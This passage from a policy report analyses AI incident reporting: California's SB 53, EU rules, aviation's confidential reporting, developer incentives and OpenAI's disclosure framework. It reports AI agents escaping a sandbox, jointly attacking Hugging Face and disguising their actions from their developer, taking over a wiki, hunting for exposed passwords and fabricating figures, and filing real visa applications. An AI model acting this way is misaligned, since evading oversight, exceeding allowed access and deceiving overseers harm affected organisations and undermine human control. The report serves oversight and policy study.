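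Definitions also need to stay the same, or someone has to measure the effect of changing them. The AI Incident Database accepts incidents under a growing set of rules, and its editors issued a much longer guide in October 2026. They could apply the old and new guides to the same sample of reports. If 100 incidents qualified under the old guide and 110 under the new one, researchers would know to attribute a 10% increase in later counts to the new guide.

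Even with exposure figures and stable definitions, the detection rate is unknown. A developer can estimate it by auditing a random sample of its logs. Suppose its users run 10 million sessions and its monitors record 800 serious incidents. Reviewers then read 100,000 randomly chosen sessions and find 40 incidents, including any the monitors had already caught. That implies about 4,000 incidents in all and a detection rate of 20%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between 15% and 28%. A sample of 10,000 sessions with 4 incidents would give the same central estimate, but the range would be about 8% to 73%, which is too wide to be much use.

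The Texas City refinery shows why an audit should start from automatic records instead of staff reports. Staff left some serious incidents out of BP's databases, but an auditor could have found the overfilled startups in the control computer's records. AI logs offer the same advantage, but they are harder to interpret than a numerical liquid level because a reviewer may take a request for attack code for ordinary security work.

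Random audits are impractical for very rare incidents, because even 100,000 sessions may contain none. A developer can instead plant realistic test cases among its ordinary traffic and see how many its monitors catch. If the monitors flag 10 of 50 test cases, the detection rate for that kind of incident is about 20%. The rate is probably lower for attacks that the testers didn't think of.

If the detection rate is known, a developer could set a trigger on the estimated number of incidents instead of the number recorded. Gomez and colleagues recommend something similar for continuous harms, based on how banks watch for fraud losses above an agreed tolerance. They acknowledge that public records contain too few AI incidents to establish a normal level, and that developers hold most of the data that could establish one.

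Public databases are more useful for triggers that need only one event. A well-documented entry about one company's agent can give every other developer enough reason to search its own logs, even if nobody knows how many similar cases are missing from the database. But the incident has to become public first. California and the European Union now require developers to report some serious incidents to the authorities. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither requires anyone to publish those reports.

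## Reporting thresholds in California and the European Union

A legal reporting threshold works like a trigger, but it requires the developer to inform an authority rather than add safeguards or pause. California's and the EU's thresholds differ enough that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach, while California officials said the company had no duty to report it.

### California's SB 53

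SB 53 became law in September 2025 and covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that these developers must report:

1. Someone obtains, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
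3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

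Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A copy of the code on Counsel Stack showed the same deadlines in May 2026.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. If thieves steal a model's weights and appear to be preparing an attack, the theft doesn't meet the first definition until someone is hurt, so neither reporting deadline starts before then.

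A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. Companies submit reports confidentially through the Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. A large developer (annual revenue above $500 million) faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report.

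SB 53 could also make a developer's own triggers enforceable. Large developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they respond to critical safety incidents. If a developer committed in its framework to pause training after its agents entered an outside system, but then kept training, the attorney general could sue for a penalty. However, the law doesn't require developers to include such a rule, and the threat of a penalty gives them a reason to keep their commitments vague.

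### The EU's two texts

Under the EU AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Gomez and colleagues point out that all four criteria require harm to have already happened, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. Article 73 of the Act sets separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

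The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed it. The Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines that start when a company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

| Event | Deadline under the EU Code | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No category of its own |
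| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | 5 days | Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Death | 10 days | 15 days, if it results from one of the listed causes |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Bodily injury counts if it results from one of the listed causes; property damage alone must exceed $1 billion |

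### Why California and the EU treated the breach differently

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later told the outlet that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In the quoted remarks, neither said which part of the definition the breach did not meet.

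*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) went through the definition in July and easily ruled out the first three categories, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. OpenAI's agents had carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, two kinds of conduct that SB 53 lists, but the harm was far too small to qualify.

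That left the fourth category, which has three conditions. The first is deception. Arnold and Llerena thought it was arguable, because the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR reported on 26 August that the agents had disguised some of them, so this condition now looks easier to meet. By then the hearing was over, and more than 15 days had passed since OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July.

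The second condition is that the deception happened outside a test designed to elicit it. This exception is narrower than Mission Local suggests when it describes SB 53 as covering incidents outside an evaluation. ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception, so the breach could still qualify even though it began in a test.

The third condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena considered the breach a long way from an event that could injure dozens of people or cause $1 billion in damage. One could reply that such an event became more likely when agents broke out of a sandbox and attacked a company together. The statute doesn't say how large an increase is "material", so a developer has to decide that about its own model.

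GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. OpenAI most likely did so under the Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which explicitly includes cyberattacks and doesn't require injury, deception or a forecast of catastrophe. If OpenAI learned of its involvement on 20 July, the five-day deadline was 25 July.

The notification doesn't prove that the EU rules required a report, since a company can also notify as a precaution. Arguably, a cybersecurity breach counts as a serious incident only if it causes one of the four harms in the Act. If so, the duty to report would depend on whether Hugging Face's losses amounted to serious harm to property.

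The notification also didn't guarantee that anyone outside OpenAI would learn from the breach. GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

OpenAI has since asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena argue that the state should lower the threshold because its reports are so short. They write that the government needs a report to find out how dangerous an incident was, so it makes little sense to require reports only of incidents already known to be dangerous. This argument is persuasive for escapes and stolen weights, which should be rare. But a rule covering every attempted escape in testing could produce thousands of reports that nobody has time to read.

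### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested how such thresholds work in practice by designing their own set and applying it to ten incidents. They assessed the law as it stood in April 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. Their framework is a flowchart with eight criteria:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
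3. Did it involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of model weights or loss of developer control? If so, escalate it at once, whether or not anyone has been harmed.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach Level 4 ("severe") or Level 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
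7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

"Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means countries should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. SB 53 instead determines whether a developer must tell its own government.

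| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002's espionage campaign | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | A pattern that crossed borders and was hard to reverse |
| Russian-linked websites that planted propaganda in training data | Escalate | The same |
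| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work | Alert | Warning of a wider risk, without severe harm |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not help cause the attack |

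The Moltbook case shows why the near-miss criterion is useful. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was Level 2 or 3, but an attacker with the same access could have caused Level 4 or 5 harm.

The framework would probably have escalated the Hugging Face breach too, because its third criterion requires only loss of developer control. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

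### Rules that wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues identify four reasons why current rules miss incidents. The first is that the rules require confirmed harm, even when the harm would come too late to act on. A developer might see that its model helped someone with a biological weapon but not see what that person did next. The people who later see the harm may not know that a model was involved.

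The researchers propose a short list of events that developers would have to report immediately, whatever the outcome. The World Health Organization has such a list for diseases, and a single case of smallpox requires notification. The proposed list would include only events where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the risk and its result.

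The researchers misstate SB 53 on this point. They write that stolen weights count if they lead to "death, bodily injury, or property damage", and cite section 1107(d)(1). The wording about property comes from section 1107(c)(1) of the Labor Code, which protects whistleblowers. The definition that governs reporting, in section 22757.11(d)(1) of the Business and Professions Code, mentions only death and bodily injury. If criminals used stolen weights to empty bank accounts, an employee could be protected for reporting the theft internally, but the developer would have no duty to report it unless the losses passed $1 billion. The mistake makes SB 53 look broader than it is, and correcting it strengthens the researchers' argument.

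The deception category is the only one of the four that doesn't require confirmed harm. But it does require materially increased catastrophic risk, which makes it much harder to use than an automatic trigger like the one for smallpox.

### Many small harms from one cause

The second reason is that the rules assess each incident separately. Gomez and colleagues rate a single sexualised image from Grok at Level 2 or 3, but millions of such images together at Level 4 or 5.

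SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident", and the statute has no provision for adding incidents together. If criminals exploited one weakness in a model to commit a thousand thefts of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, twice the $1 billion threshold, but no single theft would come close to it. The law doesn't define "incident", so a regulator could argue that the thefts were all one incident, and a developer could just as easily argue that they weren't.

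The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues propose the same for AI, with a separate time window for each of three types of shared cause: a technical fault, a model capability, or the context in which people use the model.

Grouping events by cause depends heavily on how broadly one defines the cause. "A flaw in Grok's image filter" would be a useful group, but "misuse of image generators" would include so many events that it would always exceed the limit. Grouping is harder still when a cause affects several developers. Irregular's misconfigured tests, for example, would have formed a natural group, but only for someone who could see every company's reports.

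### Definitions that developers can't apply

The third reason is the wording of the thresholds. To apply the EU's category for fundamental rights, a developer would have to list every relevant legal obligation, decide what breaches each one, and work out how a breach would show up in its data. According to Gomez and colleagues, SB 53's limits of 50 casualties and $1 billion are precise but very high. They give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls below both limits.

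That criticism is fair for the second category of SB 53 but not for the whole law, because a single bodily injury must be reported if it results from stolen weights or loss of control. The gap is widest for harm to property and mental health, which the categories for stolen weights and loss of control don't mention.

DORA again offers a middle course. Its thresholds include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, an impact in at least two EU countries, and costs above €100,000. A company can check all of these using its own records. An AI developer could count affected accounts or outside systems in the same way, although a count of accounts would be little help in assessing a single agent that had stolen its own weights.

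### Alarms on abnormal rates

The last reason is that some harms never take the form of an incident. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show signs of serious mental distress. They also cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found a severe risk of "disempowerment" in fewer than one in 1,000, though the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Neither problem has a date when it began or a point when someone could declare it over. A trigger based on the mere existence of such a problem would fire constantly, and one that required each case to be severe enough by itself might never fire.

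The researchers instead propose a tolerance, a limit on how far the rate may depart from normal. Developers would first agree on what to count, since OpenAI's "distress" and Anthropic's "disempowerment" overlap but aren't the same. They would then measure it continuously, and finally set how large a change requires a report.

Suppose the normal rate is 0.07% of users and the developer tolerates a rise of up to one-fifth, to 0.084%. In a random sample of a million users, the developer would expect 700 cases at the normal rate and 840 at the higher one. The standard deviation at the normal rate is about 26 cases, so chance would almost never produce that difference. A sample of 10,000 users would contain only about 7 cases, too few to reveal the rise.

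The baseline matters as much as the sample size. If the developer compares each quarter only with the one before, a rate that grows by 5% a quarter will never set off the alarm, even though it doubles in about three and a half years. A fixed baseline would catch this growth, but it can't show whether the original rate was acceptable. And if the number of users doubles while the rate stays the same, twice as many people are harmed. A developer would therefore need an absolute limit as well. Gomez and colleagues warn that if nobody else sets these figures, developers will set their own.

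### How far to trust the walkthrough

The stress test is better at finding gaps than at showing that the new framework closes them. The same researchers wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently and recommend exercises with outside participants.

At least two of the five escalations depend on such judgements. The framework escalates an incident for severity only at Level 4 or above. The researchers say the Grok and psychological-harm cases reached Level 4 once grouped, but that neither did in any single category of harm when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. On a strict reading of the scale, both would probably drop to alerts, leaving three escalations, four alerts and three discards.

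The GTG-1002 campaign also fits the criteria for immediate escalation poorly, because people directed it and it involved neither stolen model weights nor a weapon of mass destruction.

The test also provides little evidence about false alarms, because most of the incidents were already well known for being serious and a framework that escalated everything would have looked quite good. With only ten cases, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 74% at 95% confidence, even if the cases were a random sample and independent assessors agreed with all ten results.

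### New York and the federal process

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the law as Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in December 2025, developers have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Arnold and Llerena write that New York's law and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in terms identical to California's. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would therefore probably fall outside all three laws.

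The federal government began work on its own incident-reporting process in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was meant to fill in a practice form, and when that failed to load, it found the real one. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process.

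On 16 October three federal agencies published voluntary practices with a much lower reporting threshold than California's. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) gives the two main definitions. A "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Neither definition requires harm to anyone outside the company.

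The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications clearly fit the first definition. GTG-1002 doesn't, because "uninstructed" excludes anything an operator or an attacker told the agent to do. The definition therefore suits a trigger for loss of control, but it would miss most of the cases in misuse reports.

Companies can send these reports to two federal centres, one at the National Security Agency and one, CAISSI, at the Commerce Department, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. CAISSI may struggle to use the reports. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year.

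Reporting may yet become compulsory. The task force was considering this in October and has until about 1 February 2027 to make its recommendations, based on the 120 days reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from June, would require reports to the Secretary of Commerce. The milestones officials announced when they met the leading companies on 3 December, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), concerned auditors, board reviews and internal controls, not incident reports.

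The administration has meanwhile moved from threats towards incentives. In October the task force warned of unspecified consequences for companies that failed to report. In November its officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report based on Bloomberg. This might help because, as Hoefer explains, a candid report records what failed and when the company knew, which is evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. American aviation has offered pilots similar protection in return for reporting since the 1970s.

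## Aviation's confidential reports: who has a reason to look for incidents

In the United States, a pilot who accidentally breaks a flight rule can often avoid a fine or a suspension by reporting the mistake within ten days to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which received 106,087 reports in 2023. Several proposals would offer AI developers similar protection. But a pilot usually knows when something has gone wrong, while a developer may have to search months of records to find out and may be better off not searching.

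### How the system works

The system grew out of a missed warning. In October 1974 a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United shared what happened only within the company. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says United did report it, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, said it didn't know what to do with the information. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, and NASA began running the present system in April 1976. The FAA still pays for it, but the reports go to NASA because pilots are more likely to admit mistakes to an agency that can't punish them.

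Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report. Two analysts read each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA can send an alert without the reporter's name to an organisation that can fix it. An analyst may phone the reporter for more detail. NASA then removes the name, address and time stamp, returns that part of the form to the reporter as proof of filing, and destroys the original. Fully analysed reports go into a public database anonymously. The system had received a million reports by 2012, and its director said NASA had never broken a reporter's confidentiality, according to NBAA (2012), a business aviation association.

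The FAA can still find that a reporter broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation in an enforcement case during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

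A pilot who has used the waiver once would probably not qualify again for five years, because the finding can still go on record. The words "should have known" stop a pilot from gaining time by ignoring a mistake. The waiver doesn't cover air traffic controllers, who have a separate programme.

### What the reports have improved

NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, so the effect of an alert depends on what its recipient does. Between 2014 and 2023 NASA issued about 1,550 alerts, roughly one for every 600 reports, and a quarter of them concerned the condition of airports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport decided to repaint, enlarge and move a pavement marking that pilots might miss in bad weather. After another, FAA staff found that two charts showed different directions for a holding pattern and arranged a correction. The best-known result is the "sterile cockpit" rule, which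 bars crews from non-essential conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. The director told NBAA that the rule came out of ASRS reports.

These cases show that reports lead to repairs. It is much harder to say how many accidents the reports have prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades.

The number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, while flying became far safer. Reports dropped by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. Several people may report the same event, and the waiver gives pilots an extra reason to report mistakes that could get them into trouble. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an aviation reference entry, warns against statistical claims based only on how often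 something appears in the reports. The public database contains only some of the reports. According to an older account by InvestigateWest, a news organisation, only 20% of reports received full processing.

None of this prevents NASA from using the reports, because one good description of a confusing chart is enough to get the chart corrected.

### When a better number is worth money

At Texas City, by contrast, staff had a financial reason to keep the number of recorded injuries low. Half of most workers' bonus depended on cost-cutting and a tenth on the injury rate. Hopkins writes that the rate improved so much in 2004 that BP paid the whole workforce extra, although three workers had died that year. He thinks the bonuses drove down the *reported* rate. But once pay depends on an indicator, people have a reason to manage the indicator instead of safety.

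In his paper on drilling, Hopkins describes two ways to do this. The simpler is to discourage people from reporting. The other is to classify events so that they don't count, which he says happens with statistics on injuries that lead to time off work. For instance, a supervisor might give an injured worker light duties so that nobody records a day off.

Leak figures can be adjusted in the same way, because companies estimate the weight of a release from its pressure, its duration and the size of the hole. Suppose an engineer estimates a release of flammable gas at 510 kg, just above RP 754's outdoor Tier 1 threshold of 500 kg. If the engineer then decides that the hole was 2% narrower, the estimated area falls by about 4% and the estimated release drops to 490 kg. Hopkins considers kicks a more robust indicator because they are relatively unambiguous and hard to suppress.

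Some evidence, including the fear of reporting noted in the site's business plan, suggests that injuries at Texas City were underreported, but it doesn't show how many went unrecorded. A very low injury rate in a year with three deaths also looks suspicious, since a sprained ankle is much easier to hide than a death. However, two of those deaths were process-related, so ordinary injuries could still have fallen.

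Hopkins supports linking managers' pay to process safety, but advises companies to investigate a poor result before penalising anyone for it. A department that has fallen behind on inspections, for example, may have too few inspectors.

A trigger also attaches a penalty to an incident count, so an AI developer has similar reasons to keep the count low. In September 2026, OpenAI explained why it hadn't disclosed that its agents had taken over a German wiki. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said that the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That judgement may have been honest, but a company would have an obvious reason to reach it if a "security incident" obliged it to pause.

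### When a developer is better off not looking

A trigger can discourage a developer from searching for incidents. In a simple example, a developer has promised to add costly safeguards if a serious incident is discovered, and must decide whether to search its records. The example assumes that a search always finds the incident if there was one, that the developer keeps its promise, and that it pays no penalty for an incident it reports itself. The values are invented and are in millions of dollars.

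| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that an incident exists | 0.5 |
| q | Chance that outsiders find it if the developer doesn't look | 0.1 or 0.6 |
| F | Penalty for having missed it | 200 |
| L | Loss avoided by early repair | 30 |
| s | Cost of the safeguards that the trigger requires | 100 |
| c | Cost of looking | 5 |

If the developer looks, it pays 5 for the search and has a 50% chance of paying 100 for safeguards, for an average cost of 55. If it doesn't look, it has a 50% chance of suffering the avoidable loss of 30. In that case, outsiders might also find the incident, and the developer would then pay a total of 300 for the penalty and the safeguards.

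| | Average cost of looking | Average cost of not looking |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 55 | 0.5 × (30 + 0.1 × 300) = 30 |
| q = 0.6 | 55 | 0.5 × (30 + 0.6 × 300) = 105 |

So the developer looks when outsiders have a 60% chance of finding the incident, but not when they have a 10% chance. In general, looking pays when

p[qF + L − (1 − q)s] > c

The term (1 − q)s is the expected cost of safeguards that the developer avoids by not looking. With these values, looking leaves the developer better off when q is above about 27%.

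Making searches cheaper barely helps. At q = 0.1, the left side of the formula is −20, so the developer wouldn't look for incidents even if searching were free.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 roughly matches the model's prediction. It began its expensive search of old records after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in, when it had good reason to expect more outside scrutiny. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective later found about 17,000 posts on the German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). But the break-in also gave OpenAI reason to think further incidents were likely and worth fixing early, so the search doesn't prove that fear of discovery was the motive.

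The model's least realistic assumption may be that the developer keeps its promise. At q = 0.1, the developer would lose least by looking, repairing the fault and telling nobody. Its expected loss would be 20 (5 for the search and 15 for the risk of discovery), compared with 30 if it doesn't look and 55 if it looks and keeps its promise. Secrecy becomes less attractive if employees may talk, as they did to Reuters about the wiki.

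### Comparing the remedies

Policymakers can change different parts of this calculation. The table shows how large each change must be, on its own, for the developer to look for incidents when q = 0.1.

| Remedy | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Immunity for prompt reports | Not enough, because the model already assumes no penalty for them |
| Larger penalty for a missed incident | From 200 to more than 700 |
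| Outside audits | Raise the chance of discovery from 10% to more than 27% |
| Duty to monitor | An expected penalty of more than 25 for not looking |
| Milder trigger | Safeguards that cost less than about 44 |
| Reporting channel separate from the trigger | Self-reported incidents don't set off the trigger |

In the usual economic argument for immunity, a company compares the penalty for reporting itself with the expected penalty for staying silent. If the fine is 200 and the authorities have a 10% chance of finding out, silence costs the company 20 on average. A fine just under 20 for companies that report themselves would bring in reports while deterring violations almost as much.

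This works well if the fine is the main cost of reporting, as it probably is for most pilots. It fails for a developer that also has to pay 100 for safeguards. If the developer already knows about an incident, reporting costs it 100 even with full immunity, while silence costs an expected 30. The government would have to pay it 70 to make reporting as attractive as silence.

Immunity is more useful when outsiders are fairly likely to find the incident. Suppose a self-reported incident carried a legal cost of 60. At q = 0.4, the developer would lose by looking, but if immunity waived that cost, it would gain 20 after paying for the search.

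Audits work better than larger fines in this example because they make it more likely that the developer will face both the penalty and the cost of the safeguards. They also provide evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. But the auditor has to be able to find the incident, and a yearly check of a sample of logs might not raise q by much.

A regulator can enforce a duty to monitor without knowing whether an incident has occurred, because it can check whether a developer's monitoring covers all its training runs. But a developer could cover every run with monitors that miss incidents, so the regulator would also have to test the monitors with planted incidents.

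Aviation combines automatic monitoring with personal reports. Many airlines scan recorded flight data for deviations, and many of these programmes encourage crews to add a written report when the data triggers an alert. The recording provides evidence that a deviation happened, and the crew may be able to explain why. An AI developer could do the same by using software to find suspicious runs and protecting the engineers who explain them.

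A separate reporting channel removes s from the developer's decision. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, lists who receives the reports as one of seven design choices. Some of this already exists for AI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but it is unclear how they use it.

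Reports sent through a separate channel may never lead to stronger safeguards. A reasonable compromise is a milder trigger for incidents that the developer finds itself. Such an incident could require the developer to stop one test run and repeat an evaluation, while serious harm or an incident found by an auditor could lead to a wider pause.

Anonymous reports could also set off class triggers, under which every developer checks its own models. But so few companies train frontier models that readers could often tell which one a report came from, even with the company's name removed.

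### OpenAI's deadlines and GovAI's proposals

OpenAI published its own reporting rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, along with six reports of models misbehaving. In one case, a model that was supposed to find earnings figures searched for exposed passwords to online services. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

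Any employee can now flag a case for the safety and alignment teams, which assign it to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, give the deadlines for the two faster tracks.

| Track | Time to publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | No fixed limit |

The third track is mainly for complex cases that involve other organisations. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach would have belonged there, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore has no firm deadline for the kind of incident that other developers would most want to hear about quickly. Publishing details before the affected organisation has fixed a flaw could help attackers. That risk justifies delaying the details, but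 not the news that an incident has happened. OpenAI may issue an early notice but hasn't promised to.

The deadlines also apply only after someone has flagged a case, so they can speed up disclosure without giving the company more reason to look for incidents. The earliest of the six cases dated from October 2025, 11 months before publication. OpenAI decides what to publish, although employees who disagree can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) offers staff anonymous ways to report concerns and forbids retaliation, but the reports go to their employer. An outside body modelled on ASRS could take reports directly from engineers, who don't personally bear the losses from a pause.

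OpenAI has been less specific about warning the organisations its agents have affected. After OpenAI was slow to give notice of the Medicare intrusion, its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said in October that it contacts an organisation immediately once it is "confident" it has identified an incident. He gave no time limit but said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. He also said that some countries want a thorough analysis first, while others want to know at once. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would satisfy both.

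GovAI published seven recommendations two days after OpenAI's framework, and most address weaknesses that voluntary deadlines don't fix. Independent investigations, better ways to trace agents, and rules on what data developers must keep would make it harder to overlook or hide an incident. GovAI also wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to plan and carry out repairs, and the lessons would reach the whole industry. It recommends piloting safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.

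On its own, mandatory reporting could further discourage developers from looking for near misses, because they would have to report every one they found and each report may hurt them. The investigations and data rules would partly offset this by making near misses more likely to be discovered.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes liability protection too, and suggests a refundable bond that developers would pay up front and get back gradually if they took part in good faith. The bond would be useful because a developer could lose it for refusing to look, even if no incident ever came to light. In the example at q = 0.1, the developer's expected loss from forfeiting the bond would have to be more than 25.

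### The case against immunity

A company that an AI agent has hacked may reasonably object if the agent's developer can escape a penalty by reporting the incident. Penalties also give developers a reason to prevent incidents. With the legal cost of 60 from the earlier example, a self-reported incident costs the developer 160. Immunity reduces this to 100, so the developer will spend less on prevention. It might also report everything to protect itself, and leave the authorities to find the serious cases among the reports.

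The aviation waiver avoids some of these problems because it is narrow. It also mostly helps individuals who made honest mistakes, whereas a developer decides how much to spend on containing its agents. A waiver for developers could copy aviation's exclusions by covering only accidental incidents that caused no serious harm, with no similar case in the past five years. It could waive fines but still require developers to compensate victims and fix the fault. A failed sandbox escape would then usually qualify, but the Hugging Face breach probably wouldn't.

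Regulators could also reduce the penalty for self-reported incidents instead of waiving it entirely. At q = 0.4, a developer that already knows about an incident expects to pay 120 if it stays silent, or 100 for safeguards if it reports. A regulator could therefore charge it up to 20 for a self-reported incident without making silence cheaper. To set the amount, the regulator would need a rough estimate of q, which is difficult to get when nobody knows how many incidents remain hidden.

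A limited waiver for near misses seems worth trying, as GovAI suggests, but only alongside audits that make it risky not to report. Even then, the additional reports would improve decisions about safeguards only if minor incidents help predict major ones, which is especially uncertain for biological misuse.

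## Biological misuse: whether frequent minor events foretell a catastrophe

Developers often find fraud and deepfakes, but there is no publicly known case of AI helping in a mass-casualty biological attack. A rise in common kinds of misuse would be a useful warning if it predicted such an attack. Safety engineers have argued about a similar inference since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich published a ratio of minor accidents to major ones.

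### Heinrich's triangle

Heinrich studied accidents at around 1,500 organisations, according to The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*. He concluded that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich was writing about similar accidents. If 330 workers slip on the same wet stair, perhaps 300 are unhurt, 29 get bruises and one breaks a hip. Later users often applied the ratio to accidents of every kind at a site.

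The triangle combines three claims:

1. The ratio of minor to major accidents is fixed.
2. Minor and major accidents have the same causes, which researchers call the common-cause hypothesis.
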